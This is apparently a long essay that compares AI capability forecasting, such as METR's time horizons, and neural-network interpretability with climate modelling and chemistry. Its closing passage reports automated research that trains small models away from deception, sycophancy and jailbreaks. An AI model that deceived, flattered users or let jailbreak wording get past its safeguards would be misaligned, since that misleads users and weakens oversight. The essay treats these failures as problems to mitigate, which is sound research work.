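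*Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) tested four learned ensembles on thresholds up to two standard deviations beyond the old record, based on the local year-to-year variation of the monthly extremes. At two days ahead, the learned models' advantage over the physics-based ensemble for heat grew from 18–34% at the record to 55–62% at the furthest threshold. But only 28 heat cases lay that far out, and some probably came from the same heatwave. At the record itself, about 99% of WeatherNext 2's gain came from giving fewer false alarms on days when no record fell. When records did fall, it was 3% worse than the physics-based ensemble. For wind the results were mixed, and one small learned model was worse throughout.

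Together, these studies undermine the general claim that learned models cannot forecast beyond their training records. The better evidence now favours learned ensembles for heat, while the question is still open for wind. As Van Velthoven and colleagues point out, a local record is not necessarily new to the network. Britain first reached 40 °C in July 2022, but the training data for a global network include thousands of such days from hotter countries. A climate 3 °C warmer would be a much harder test, and one year of records is little evidence of how the models would perform in it.

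### Three futures from one set of AI measurements

METR, a nonprofit organisation in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, measures them by the length of the tasks they can do. It records how long skilled people take over each of 228 tasks, mostly in software, and fits a curve to each AI model's success rate:

$$p = \frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here $t$ is the human time for the task, and $h$ is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, which METR calls its 50% time horizon. The slope $\beta$ measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, has a horizon of about 12 hours. In a post on the method's limitations, one of its main authors corrects the misreading that this means the model works alone for 12 hours (METR 2026). The model also often fails on much shorter tasks, and it succeeds 80% of the time only on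 tasks of up to about 70 minutes.

The horizon has grown roughly exponentially, so with a doubling time of $d$ days, a 12-hour horizon is projected to reach $12 \times 2^{365/d}$ hours a year later. In January, METR (2026) gave three doubling times that differ only in the years included in the fit.

| Models released from | Doubling time | 12 hours becomes, after a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 44 hours |
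| 2023 | 131 days | 83 hours |
| 2024 | 89 days | 206 hours |

In working weeks of 40 hours, that is a range from just over one week to just over five.

All three figures predate a correction that METR (2026) reported in March. A statistical setting had made its curves slightly too shallow, and fixing it lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%. The 12-hour figure includes the fix, but the doubling times do not. The fix would probably change them only a little. Two years of growth at 89 days per doubling is about eight doublings, and a 20% cut at the end removes about a third of a doubling, so the doubling time would become about 92 days and the projection about 188 hours.

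The horizon itself is much less certain. The March post reports the horizon of Opus 4.6 under many other reasonable choices. Leaving out the publicly available tasks lowered it to 7 hours 11 minutes, and correcting for errors in the estimated human times lowered it to about 7 hours 38 minutes. Counting every task under 15 minutes as a success also lowered it, from 12 hours to 9, because occasional failures on easy tasks flatten the fitted curve, and a flatter curve crosses 50% at a longer task length. The estimate can therefore fall when a model improves, which shows that the method works poorly at the edge of its range. METR thinks the choice of tasks matters more than any of these, often changing the horizon by a factor of two in either direction. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives METR's full interval for Opus 4.6 as 5 to 66 hours, and METR warns on its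 results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that values above 16 hours are unreliable.

Newer work partly supports the trend. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, included the uncertainty in the human times and found that doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons themselves changed much more, rising by 28–47% when failed human attempts were counted. If every horizon is too low by the same factor, the doubling time stays the same. But Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are about equally hard for AI models. Going from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains, so a steady doubling of the horizon need not mean steady progress.

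METR's latest results date from 20 November and appear in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added longer and more open-ended tasks, and some capabilities still improve exponentially. The article gives a doubling time of four months for the earlier chart, a rate at which a 12-hour time horizon would grow to 96 hours in a year. It also reports that when AI models designed new evaluations, METR's staff judged none of them useful.

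All of these projections assume exponential growth, and that assumption is their structural uncertainty. Suppose instead that the horizon follows an S-shaped curve that initially doubles every 89 days, passes through 12 hours today and levels off at 100 hours. A year ago this curve would have given 47 minutes and the exponential 42, a difference too small for METR's measurements to detect. A year from now they give 70 hours and 206 hours. METR prefers the exponential because it fitted the data up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, and because growth has not slowed yet. Those are reasonable grounds, but a ceiling would not show in the data until the horizon came close to it.

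### What an intercomparison of AI projections would need

The three doubling times make up a small ensemble whose members share one set of tasks, largely the same AI models and one kind of curve. They have even more in common than the Norwegian and American climate models do, so their spread from 44 to 206 hours can't be relied on to contain the true value.

An AI version of CMIP would start with prescribed scenarios for growth in computing power, training data and the use of AI for AI research. These would act somewhat like forcings in a climate model. METR's trend lines have time on the horizontal axis, but time doesn't cause progress. The use of AI for AI research has apparently changed already. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR spent eleven weeks with Anthropic's internal data and estimated that the company's progress on well-defined tasks had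 been 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous 19 months, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to AI itself, with great uncertainty, and ruled out faster growth in computing power as the cause. Before publication, Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful, so outsiders can't check the 80% estimate. If it is roughly right, a line fitted to 2024 and 2025 describes conditions different from today's.

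Modellers would then run the same scenarios through structurally different projections. One might extrapolate over time, another relate capability to computing power, and a third represent research as an economic process with bottlenecks. The modellers would also have to agree on what to project. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that at 80% reliability the length of OpenAI's real research tasks grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart implied. Naam and METR may each be right about the quantity they chose. Climate modellers have the same trouble with local rainfall, but they all report global temperature as well.

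Finally, every projection would have to reproduce data from a period that its author had left out of the fit. On METR's revised scale, GPT-4 (March 2023) had a horizon of 3.5 minutes and Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) one of 60 minutes, which implies a doubling time of about 174 days. Extending that trend by nine months gives 178 minutes for November 2025. METR measured 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, which came out that month, with an interval of 170 to 729. The forecast was too low by a factor of 1.8 but still fell inside the interval. It would take more than one such test, perhaps twenty, to tell a poor projection from a poor measurement.

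### Energy budgets and ice ages

Climate models must conserve energy, water and mass in any climate. If a model's planet absorbs more heat than it emits, the difference must appear as warmer oceans or melted ice. If it doesn't, the modeller knows the code has an error. These constraints rule out many possible futures before anyone compares them with data. Projections of AI capabilities have no comparable constraint. Chips and electricity limit how much computing a company can do, but no known law converts computing into the length of task an AI can complete, so limits of 44 hours and 2,000 hours next year are both possible on paper.

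Past natural events can also test climate models. When Mount Pinatubo erupted in 1991, James Hansen's group at NASA predicted that the haze would cool the planet by about half a degree, and it did. Ice cores and sediments show that the Earth was 5 to 7 °C colder at the height of the last ice age than before industrialisation. CESM2, an American model with one of the highest climate sensitivities in CMIP6, simulated a cooling of about 11 °C. The mismatch led its developers to a faulty limit on ice crystals in the model's clouds, and removing the limit lowered its sensitivity. No 20th-century record had exposed the fault as clearly.

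AI has no past period as different from its present as an ice age is from today's climate. Computing power, spending and data have all risen together since 2019, so there has been no time when one fell and the others didn't. Older models are also becoming harder to study. When METR revised its tasks, it re-tested only 14 of 33 models, partly because companies had withdrawn some of the old ones. Keeping every important model available for testing would be cheap compared with training a new one, and it would give future forecasters a record of the past, much as ice cores do for climate scientists.

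## Why does chemistry need its own rules if quantum mechanics governs it?

Climate modellers need approximations for clouds and other small-scale processes, but chemists need them for almost every molecule. Paul Dirac, one of the founders of quantum mechanics, wrote in *Quantum Mechanics of Many-Electron Systems* (1929) that physicists now knew the laws behind "a large part of physics and the whole of chemistry", and that the only difficulty was that applying them exactly led to equations too complicated to solve.

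*Between Accuracy and Manageability*, a history of quantum chemistry, describes how early hopes of deriving chemistry from physics gave way to pessimism in the 1930s. Chemists who used quantum mechanics developed their own methods and vocabulary instead.

### Ten electrons, thirty coordinates

The equation is Schrödinger's:

$$\hat{H}\Psi = E\Psi$$

The wavefunction $\Psi$ has a value for every possible arrangement of the particles, and the square of its size gives the probability of that arrangement. The Hamiltonian $\hat{H}$ is a rule that accounts for the particles' energy of motion and the electrical forces between them. A solution is a wavefunction that $\hat{H}$ turns into a multiple of itself, and the multiplier $E$ is the energy of the molecule.

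A wavefunction for $n$ electrons has $3n$ dimensions, because each electron's position takes three coordinates (Keith, Vassilev-Galindo and colleagues, 2021, *Combining Machine Learning and Computational Chemistry for Predictive Insights Into Chemical Systems*). Water has ten electrons, so its wavefunction has 30 dimensions. A coarse table with ten grid points along each coordinate would hold $10^{30}$ values. At eight bytes each, that is more than a million times the world's data storage. Each extra electron makes the table 1,000 times larger. Swapping two electrons of the same spin only changes the sign of the wavefunction, which cuts the table for water to about $7\times10^{25}$ values, still far too many to store.

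Weather models store a few numbers, such as wind and temperature, for each point in ordinary space, so twice as much air needs only twice as many numbers. A table describing electrons has to cover every combination of their positions, because electrons repel one another and the chance of finding one in a certain place depends on where all the others are.

A neural network's answer is much easier to calculate exactly, and a computer can usually do it within seconds, but the calculation does not explain the answer. Chemists would have the same problem if someone solved the Schrödinger equation for water exactly, because nobody could read acidity off $10^{30}$ numbers. Chemistry therefore has its own rules partly because exact calculation takes too much computing and partly because chemists need concepts that the equation does not contain, and only the second reason applies to neural networks.

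### Trading exactness for cost

Dirac was soon looking for approximations himself. In *Note on Exchange Phenomena in the Thomas Atom* (1930), he judged Douglas Hartree's "self-consistent field" the best method available, though hardly practical for very many electrons. Its modern form is the Hartree-Fock method.

Chemists first treat the nuclei as fixed, since even the lightest nucleus is about 1,800 times heavier than an electron. This simplification is called the Born-Oppenheimer approximation. Then they treat each electron as if it moved in the average electric field of the others. The computer starts with a guess at each electron's wavefunction, calculates the average field, solves for each electron in that field, and repeats with the new wavefunctions until they stop changing. On the coarse grid above, water's ten electrons now need ten tables of 1,000 values, or 10,000 numbers.

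The Hartree-Fock method misses correlation, the way electrons avoid one another from moment to moment. Keith and colleagues put the missing energy at about 1% of the total. The total energy of water is about 48,000 kilocalories per mole (kcal/mol, the energy for about $6\times10^{23}$ molecules), so even half a percent is 240 kcal/mol, about twice what it takes to break one of water's bonds. Part of the error cancels when chemists subtract one energy from another, but enough remains that the method predicts most molecular crystals would fall apart.

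Density functional theory starts from the electron density, the average number of electrons per unit volume at each point, which depends on only three coordinates however many electrons the molecule has. In principle the density determines the molecule's lowest energy, but nobody knows the exact formula. The usual version, named after Walter Kohn and Lu Jeu Sham, replaces the real electrons with imaginary ones that don't interact but have the same density. This gives most of the molecule's energy exactly, and the rest goes into one correction, called the exchange-correlation term.

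The table uses the growth rates that Keith and colleagues give, and shows what happens to the cost when the molecule doubles in size.

| Method | Main simplification | Cost for a molecule twice as large |
|---|---|---|
| Full configuration interaction | None, apart from a finite set of building-block functions | About 670 billion times, going from 10 to 20 electrons |
| CCSD(T), the "gold standard" | Includes only some rearrangements of the electrons | 128 times |
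| Hartree-Fock | Average field | 16 times |
| Kohn-Sham density functional theory | Approximate correction term | 8 times |
| Semi-empirical methods | Fitted functions replace most of the calculation | 4 times |

Chemists call a method chemically accurate if its errors are below about 1 kcal/mol, roughly the error of a standard heat measurement. The threshold is strict for a good reason. If two forms of a molecule differ in energy by $\Delta E$ (strictly, free energy), the ratio of their amounts at equilibrium is

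$$e^{\Delta E/RT}$$

where $RT$ is about 0.59 kcal/mol at room temperature. An error of 1 kcal/mol makes the predicted ratio wrong by a factor of about 5. The most popular versions of density functional theory, B3LYP and PBE, typically have errors of 2 to 4 kcal/mol, which means a factor of between about 30 and 850. Keith and colleagues call this range an oversimplification and advise chemists to test a method on cases like their own.

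PBE and B3LYP also show two ways of choosing an approximation. Physicists set the constants in PBE from conditions that the exact formula must satisfy. The "3" in B3LYP refers to three constants that Axel Becke set in 1993 by fitting them to measured energies of atoms and small molecules. Semi-empirical methods rely more on fitting. They keep the outline of Hartree-Fock, drop most of the terms for repulsion between electrons, and replace the rest with simple functions whose constants chemists fit to data. For some kinds of molecule, they are as accurate as methods that need far more computation.

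A fitted method can also give the right answer for the wrong reason. Keith and colleagues warn that the errors in a poor description of a molecule sometimes cancel. They also point out that two methods may agree to within a fraction of a kilocalorie while both are far from the experimental value.

### Does quantum mechanics give a molecule its shape?

According to *Reframing the Reduction Emergence Debate around Chemistry*, philosophers of science more or less agreed until the late 20th century that chemistry was one of the least problematic cases of reduction to physics. Molecular structure is the main reason some changed their minds.

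Ethanol, the alcohol in drinks, and dimethyl ether both consist of two carbon atoms, six hydrogens and an oxygen, joined in different orders. Ethanol boils at 78 °C and the ether at −24 °C. But the full Hamiltonian depends only on which nuclei and electrons are present, so it is the same for both substances. *A Commentary on Robin Hendry's Views on Molecular Structure* (Scerri, 2024) explains that chemists recover the difference only by fixing the nuclei in place, so they assume the structure instead of deriving it. Many philosophers therefore say that chemists put structure in "by hand".

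A deeper difficulty is that the exact equation for an isolated molecule treats all directions alike. Its lowest-energy solution should therefore be spherically symmetrical, but a water molecule is bent.

Robin Hendry, a philosopher at Durham University, concludes that molecular structure is emergent, meaning that it has causal powers that the molecule's particles and their forces do not account for. He thinks structure also influences those particles, which philosophers call downward causation. He accepts that failed calculations alone can't establish this, because the approximations may be at fault, but he holds that there is at least as much evidence for emergence as for reduction.

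Scerri disagrees, and proposes that a newly formed molecule may start as a superposition, a quantum combination of ethanol and ether. Contact with its surroundings, even with a grain of dust, would then leave it as one or the other within femtoseconds (millionths of a billionth of a second), a process called decoherence. He also argues that a future theory might derive molecular structure, just as later quantum mechanics derived what Niels Bohr's early model of the atom had to assume, that electrons could have only certain energies. Seifert, in *The Strong Emergence of Molecular Structure*, argues that Hendry's position is coherent only if a molecule as a whole can affect its own parts over time, and that even then it faces three challenges that no one has met.

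In *Philip Ball wonders to what extent molecular structures are metaphorical*, Ball notes that if decoherence explains molecular structure, molecules owe their structures to their environment. He asks what this means for a molecule alone in interstellar space. He thinks it is unclear whether anyone can extract structure from quantum theory, or only use the theory to make sense of structure afterwards.

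The phrase "by hand" is somewhat unfair to the chemists, because they don't have to choose ethanol in advance. They can fix the nuclei of the nine atoms in any arrangement, calculate its energy, and repeat this for as many arrangements as they like. The resulting energy landscape has separate valleys for ethanol and for the ether, and quantum mechanics gives the position and depth of each valley and the height of the ridge between them. The chemists do assume that nuclei have definite positions, and decoherence is a plausible reason why nuclei have them. No experiment has shown the particles in a molecule departing from the Schrödinger equation, as Hendry's downward causation would seem to require. So Scerri has the stronger argument, even though nobody has finished the derivation.

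Nobody needs to argue about whether a neural network's output follows from its multiplications, since anyone with the weights can check. But researchers can attribute structure to a network that comes from the assumptions of the tools they use to study it.

### Bonds and features

Edward Frankland introduced the word "bond" in the 19th century for the lines that join atoms in a diagram, and he warned that his diagrams showed neither the shape of molecules nor the positions of their atoms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Chemistry* describes the concept as central to chemical prediction and explanation but difficult to define precisely. Chemists still don't agree on a definition, and different quantum-mechanical models of bonding give fundamentally different accounts of what a bond is.

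The concept of a bond is useful because each type of bond has roughly the same energy in different molecules. Textbooks list averages of 83 kcal/mol for a single bond between two carbon atoms, 86 for carbon and oxygen, 99 for carbon and hydrogen, and 111 for oxygen and hydrogen. Ethanol has five carbon-hydrogen bonds and one of each of the others, for a total of 775. Dimethyl ether, which has the same atoms, has two carbon-oxygen and six carbon-hydrogen bonds, for a total of 766. Ethanol should therefore be more stable by about 9 kcal/mol, and the measured difference is about 12. This sum takes a minute, while an exact quantum mechanical solution for the 26 electrons in either molecule is infeasible.

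On the structural conception, a bond is a part of the molecule, located between two atoms, that holds them together. On the energetic conception, there is only bonding, which means that the molecule as a whole has a lower energy than its separate atoms. *Quantum mechanics and the chemical bond* illustrates this with helium, which forms no two-atom molecule because the pair would have a higher energy than the separate atoms. In 2008 the philosopher Michael Weisberg argued for dropping the structural conception because, as quantum chemists refined their models, predictions improved when electrons could spread over the whole molecule and not just between pairs of atoms.

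Hendry replied that two atoms and some part of the electron density are enough to identify a bond, wherever individual electrons may be. Jerome Berson found a problem for the energetic view, a molecule that seems to become less stable when a bond forms. Richard Bader offered a precise definition based on paths through the electron density, which X-ray experiments can measure. But it counts too many bonds, assigning 60 to an argon atom trapped inside a ball of 60 carbon atoms, although argon normally forms none.

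Features are the nearest thing to bonds in the study of neural networks. A feature is a pattern in a network's internal numbers that corresponds to something meaningful. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, has features for Texas. Simon and colleagues list defining features formally among their ten open problems. In the meantime, interpretability researchers usually assume that a feature is a direction in the space of internal numbers, sits in identifiable parts of the network, and is active for only a few inputs. Simon and colleagues say these assumptions are often implicit, and hope theory will show when they hold.

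A program that searches a network for rarely active directions can return some even if the network doesn't compute with them, so the structure researchers find may come from their method. A formal definition of a feature might not help much. If a feature were any direction that changes the output when researchers push the internal numbers along it, a layer with two numbers could have infinitely many features, which is Bader's problem on a larger scale.

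Hendry (2016) argues in *Structure as Abstraction* that structure depends on what one chooses to ignore, so the same substance has different structures at different scales of energy, length and time. The features of a neural network may also depend on the level of detail. If so, a researcher might find a single "Texas" feature at one level and dozens for its cities and history at another, and neither count would be wrong.

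The example of chemical bonds suggests that the main obstacle is the lack of a table of features that carries over from one network to another, rather than the lack of an agreed definition of "feature". Chemists disagree about whether an argon atom inside a ball of carbon atoms is bonded to it, but they all draw ethanol the same way, and their average bond energies work for molecules that weren't used to calculate the averages.

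### Scaling laws as semi-empirical rules

Researchers can predict a large network's loss from smaller ones without knowing its features. Scaling laws have the form

$$L = A\,C^{-b}$$

where $L$ is the loss, $C$ is the amount of computation, and $A$ and $b$ are constants that researchers fit to training runs. Kaplan and co-authors found in 2020 that $b$ was about 0.05 for language models. Ten times the computation then lowers the loss by about 11%, and halving the loss takes about a million times as much computation.

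Semi-empirical chemistry and the power law for a neural network's loss both rely on fitted constants, but chemists take the form of their equations from quantum mechanics. The power law came from experiments, and theorists still disagree about why it holds. It is more like Boyle's law for gases, which Boyle found by measurement two centuries before anyone could derive it properly.

Rules for transferring training settings are closer to semi-empirical chemistry. Maximal update parameterization, which carries a learning rate from a small network to a large one, writes it as

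$$\eta = \eta_0 \cdot \text{width}^{\,c}$$

Theorists derive the exponent $c$ by working out what keeps training well behaved in an infinitely wide network, and engineers find $\eta_0$ by trial on a small one. As in a semi-empirical method, the form of the rule comes from theory and the number from experiment. Simon and colleagues describe a simpler rule of the same type for batch size, the number of examples in each training step. If engineers double both the batch size and the learning rate and halve the number of steps, training follows nearly the same course. With the adaptive training methods usual for language models, the learning rate should grow only with the square root of the batch size.

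The rule for width works better than its derivation justifies. The theory describes extremely wide networks, but the width of real networks is much smaller than the size of their datasets. Theorists are still working out why a good learning rate converges so quickly as width grows. Chemists are used to this situation, since density functional theory was useful for decades before anyone could say clearly when it would fail.

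Semi-empirical chemistry predicts energies, which are much more useful than the loss that scaling laws predict. From the energy landscape, chemists can work out which molecules are stable, how they vibrate and how fast they react. Developers can't work out a network's behavior from its loss in this way, so better scaling laws would do little to help them predict what the next model will do.

### Chemistry's short list of parts

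Chemists need constants for only a small number of elements. The periodic table has 118, and most of the molecules in living things use only six of them. Every carbon atom has six protons, whatever it is part of. Once chemists have fitted the constants for carbon, they can therefore use them in a molecule that nobody has ever made, although the method may still do badly there.

Networks aren't known to have parts like this. Their neurons are simple and alike, as electrons are, but researchers have no agreed list of the features that networks build from them. They do not know whether such a list would have a thousand entries or a billion, or whether it would differ between models.

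There is some reason to hope that it would. Simon and colleagues report that networks have similar internal representations even when they differ in design and data, not just in seed, and that this similarity grows with size and performance. One explanation is that the patterns come from the data. If so, models that learn from the same human writing might share many features. But even if researchers agreed on how to measure this similarity, it would not imply that the networks share a common set of parts.

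A direct test would use the same method as the bond tables. Researchers would measure what a set of features does in several models, then use those measurements to predict the behaviour of a model they had left out. If the predictions held up, researchers would have something like elements to tabulate, but if they failed, researchers would have to work out separate rules for each new model.

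## How did chemists predict before they had a theory?

Chemists used the periodic table for decades before anyone could explain it. Dmitri Mendeleev, a Russian chemist, published his version in 1869, when nobody knew that atoms had nuclei. Physicists could not explain the lengths of its rows until the 1920s. Before then, chemists used the table to predict the properties of elements no one had discovered. With equally little theory, they later found a rule for reaction rates and a catalyst that much of the world's food supply depends on.

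### Gaps in a table

Mendeleev listed the known elements by atomic weight, the mass of an atom on a scale that puts hydrogen at about 1. Chemical properties recurred as the weights rose. Lithium, sodium and potassium, for example, are all soft metals that react with water. When he lined up similar elements in groups, some places stayed empty, and he concluded that these belonged to undiscovered elements.

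Mendeleev made detailed predictions for three of the missing elements. Stewart (2018) explains in *Mendeleev's predictions* that Mendeleev interpolated from the elements around each gap. One gap lay between silicon (28) and tin (118) in their group, and between zinc (65) and arsenic (75) in their row. Those four atomic weights average 71.5, and Mendeleev predicted 72. The four elements' densities average about 5.6 g/cm³, and he predicted 5.5. He called the missing element eka-silicon, after the Sanskrit word for "one". The German chemist Clemens Winkler isolated it in 1886 and named it germanium.

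| Mendeleev's name | Element and year of discovery | Atomic weight, predicted | Atomic weight, measured | Density, predicted | Density, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eka-aluminium | Gallium, 1875 | 68 | 69.7 | 6.0 | 5.91 |
| Eka-boron | Scandium, 1879 | 44 | 45.0 | 3.5 (oxide) | 3.86 (oxide) |
| Eka-silicon | Germanium, 1886 | 72 | 72.6 | 5.5 | 5.32 |

(Nobody made pure scandium metal until 1937, so its densities are for the oxide.)

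The philosopher Andrea Woody has questioned whether Mendeleev got these numbers from his table. According to *How Mendeleev issued his predictions*, a reply to her, there is compelling evidence that he did.

Mendeleev also used the table to overrule measurements. Chemists gave uranium an atomic weight of 120, and he doubled it to 240 because the table had no place for such an element at 120. The modern value is 238. He was wrong about tellurium, which had a measured weight of 128. The table required it to be lighter than iodine, which weighs about 127. In his 1889 lecture *The Periodic Law of the Chemical Elements*, Mendeleev announced that a new measurement had put tellurium near 125. Today's values are 127.6 for tellurium and 126.9 for iodine, so the old measurement was right. He also said in the lecture that chemists did not understand the reason for the periodic law. Henry Moseley's X-ray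 experiments of 1913 and 1914 showed that an element's place depends on the electric charge of its nucleus, which is 52 for tellurium and 53 for iodine. Weight usually rises with charge, which is why Mendeleev's table mostly worked.

Mendeleev mentioned ten more elements in passing, and chemists later found five with roughly the right properties and weights within about four units of his figures. The other five, with predicted weights from about 140 to 175, do not exist as he described them. They fell in the region of the lanthanides, fifteen metals with nearly identical chemistry, for which his table had no room. Late in life he also predicted two gases lighter than hydrogen. One was the ether, which 19th-century physicists thought carried light. The other was coronium, which was supposed to explain a green line in the light of the Sun's outer atmosphere that is now known to come from iron.

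Scerri counts eight successes among Mendeleev's fifteen predictions and calls that unimpressive. Stewart replies that the five failures among the lanthanides were a single mistake repeated, and that the two gases had nothing to do with the table. Stewart's count is fairer, but the lanthanide mistake shows a limit of interpolation. It worked where the pattern held on both sides of a gap, but chemists could not tell from it where a new pattern began. Even Mendeleev's 1904 table left out most of the lanthanides, although chemists had identified thirteen of these and related metals by then. In 1905 Alfred Werner gave them a block of their own.

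### One constant for the group, one for the reaction

Louis Hammett, an American chemist, published a more precise rule in 1937. It concerns molecules such as benzoic acid, a ring of six carbon atoms with an acid group attached. Chemists can attach a second group, called a substituent, on the opposite side of the ring, which makes the acid stronger or weaker. If $K_0$ is the strength of plain benzoic acid (the equilibrium constant for losing a hydrogen ion) and $K$ is its strength with the substituent, then

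$$\log_{10}\frac{K}{K_0} = \rho\,\sigma$$

Here $\sigma$ depends only on the substituent and $\rho$ only on the reaction. Hammett set $\rho$ to 1 for benzoic acid in water, so chemists could calculate $\sigma$ directly from acid strengths. A nitro group (one nitrogen and two oxygen atoms) has a $\sigma$ of 0.778, which makes the acid $10^{0.778} \approx 6$ times as strong.

The equation is useful because the same $\sigma$ works for other reactions and for their rates. Alkali breaks down ethyl benzoate, an ester of the same acid, in a reaction with a $\rho$ of about 2.5. A nitro group should therefore speed it up by a factor of $10^{2.5 \times 0.778}$, or about 88. A methoxy group, with a $\sigma$ of −0.268, should slow it to about a fifth of its normal rate. With $\sigma$ for 20 substituents and $\rho$ for 30 reactions, a chemist can estimate 600 results from 50 constants.

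Nothing in the theory of equilibria or reaction rates implied that this would work, and Hammett found it in the data. Chemists also learn from the equation's failures. Phenol has a ring like benzoic acid's, but its acidic hydrogen sits on an oxygen atom attached directly to the ring. Its $\rho$ is about 2, so the equation predicts that a nitro group increases its acidity by a factor of less than 40. The true factor is nearly 700, because when phenol loses its hydrogen, the remaining negative charge can spread through the ring to the nitro group, which it cannot do in benzoic acid. Chemists now use a second set of constants for such cases. If a plot of results against $\sigma$ bends where it should be straight, they suspect that the reaction has switched to a different mechanism.

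### Two and a half thousand catalysts

Chemists can use the Hammett equation to predict how a known reaction will change. In 1909 the German company BASF had the harder problem of finding a substance that would make a reaction practical. Fritz Haber had shown that nitrogen from the air combines with hydrogen to make ammonia, the raw material for fertiliser, if the gases pass over osmium at high pressure. Osmium acted as a catalyst, a substance that speeds up a reaction without being used up, but it was far too scarce for a factory. Nobody could predict which other substances would catalyse the reaction.

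Alwin Mittasch's team at BASF searched for an ammonia catalyst by trial and error. By the usual figures, they had tested about 2,500 substances in 6,500 runs by 1912, using small high-pressure reactors that held a few grams of catalyst in a replaceable cartridge. A sample of Swedish iron ore worked surprisingly well, although pure iron worked badly. The chemists suspected that impurities made the difference and began adding them on purpose. Iron with a little aluminium oxide, potassium and calcium worked better than any other catalyst that was cheap enough, and BASF opened its first ammonia plant in 1913. Manufacturers still use much the same recipe.

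The chemist Gerhard Ertl established the mechanism in the 1970s and early 1980s, more than sixty years after the discovery. He studied clean iron crystals in a vacuum and found that the slowest step is splitting nitrogen molecules on the iron surface. The separate nitrogen atoms then pick up hydrogen one atom at a time to form ammonia.

Screening succeeded without this knowledge because the chemists could measure what BASF hoped to sell, which was the ammonia in the gas leaving the reactor. A single run was also cheap, and a substance that did well in a small reactor usually did well in a large one. The team had to test separately for poisons such as sulphur, because traces of it in the gas can ruin a catalyst that looks excellent in a short test with clean gas. A screen needs a measurement that tracks the wanted property, and it can miss problems that the measurement does not capture.

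### Alchemy and its defenders

In December 2017 the machine learning conference NIPS, now called NeurIPS, gave its "test of time" award to Ali Rahimi and Benjamin Recht for a ten-year-old paper. Rahimi said in his acceptance talk that machine learning had become alchemy, meaning that researchers had methods that worked but could not explain why.

Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Facebook, disagreed sharply. In *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, he wrote that devices almost always come before the theory, as the telescope, the steam engine and the aeroplane did. He said theorists prefer simple problems and take on a complicated one only after it becomes useful. He also thought the accusation was dangerous. He argued that researchers had once abandoned working neural networks for over ten years because nobody could prove that training would converge, and he compared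 this to looking for lost keys under a street light because that is where one can see.

In *Response to Yann LeCun*, Rahimi agreed that alchemical methods were important and denied that he was asking for theory for its own sake. He wanted "simple experiments, simple theorems" that would teach newcomers what experienced engineers knew by intuition. Rahimi and Recht explained more clearly in *An Addendum to Alchemy* (2017) that rigour meant better experiments more than extra mathematics. They complained that "empirical" had come to mean beating benchmarks or trying things until they worked.

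Engineers adjust a network's design until gradient descent can train it well. A faster training method may then do worse on new data because engineers have selected the designs to suit gradient descent. Someone who compares only scores would wrongly conclude that the new method is bad.

The history of ammonia supports LeCun, since BASF made fertiliser for decades without knowing how the catalyst worked. But Mittasch's chemists also did what Rahimi wanted. When the Swedish ore worked well, they asked what was in it and added the ingredients separately to find out which ones mattered. After Rahimi explained what he meant, the two men disagreed about little except whether "alchemy" was a fair word.

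Researchers have since run many experiments of the kind Rahimi asked for. Kwok and colleagues' copying experiment, for example, changes one weight and keeps everything else the same, and experiments in 2021 showed that curvature climbs to the edge of stability. Rules for scaling the learning rate with width have replaced some of the trial and error. But Gavranović (2024) argues in his doctoral thesis, *Fundamental Components of Deep Learning*, that deep learning is still at the alchemy stage and that "there is no periodic table of neural network architectures". He says researchers lack an understanding of the building blocks at an intermediate scale. His remedy is category theory, an abstract branch of mathematics that describes how structures combine, so he wants much more mathematics than Rahimi did.

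An equation like Hammett's, with one constant for each change to a design and another for each kind of network, may be a more realistic aim than a periodic table of architectures. Mendeleev could expect chemists to fill the gaps in his table because nature fixes which elements can exist. Engineers invent architectures, so a gap in a table of architectures need not correspond to anything.

### Screening for settings, and for better behaviour

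Engineers choose most hyperparameters by screening. They train many small networks with different settings and keep the one with the lowest loss on examples held back from training. Six settings with five plausible values each give 15,625 combinations, but nobody has to try them all. If an engineer tries 60 combinations at random, the chance that at least one is among the best 5% is

$$1 - 0.95^{60} \approx 95\%$$

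This is true for any number of settings and requires no theory, but it does require that good settings are reasonably common. If only one candidate in 10,000 were good, 60 random tries would have a 0.6% chance of finding one, and 2,500 tries about a 22% chance. Mittasch's team soon stopped searching at random, because their results with the Swedish ore showed them where to look.

Several groups have now used AI agents to apply the same trial-and-error approach to alignment. In *A3*, Zhang, Sleight and Benton (2026) built an agent that reduces known faults such as political bias. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, reports that agents outperformed human researchers at finding ways to train a strong model under a weaker model's supervision.

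Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) ran the largest of these screens, reported in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. They chose ten failures, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong) and jailbreaks (requests worded to get past a model's safeguards). For each failure, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel on a small open model for up to 48 hours. Each agent repeatedly read the literature and the other agents' results, proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip, and received a score. Across all experiments, the agents proposed 1,601 methods.

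The score came from three to five public tests of the failure. For each test, Chen and colleagues calculated the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

$$c = \frac{\text{score after training} - \text{score before}}{1 - \text{score before}}$$

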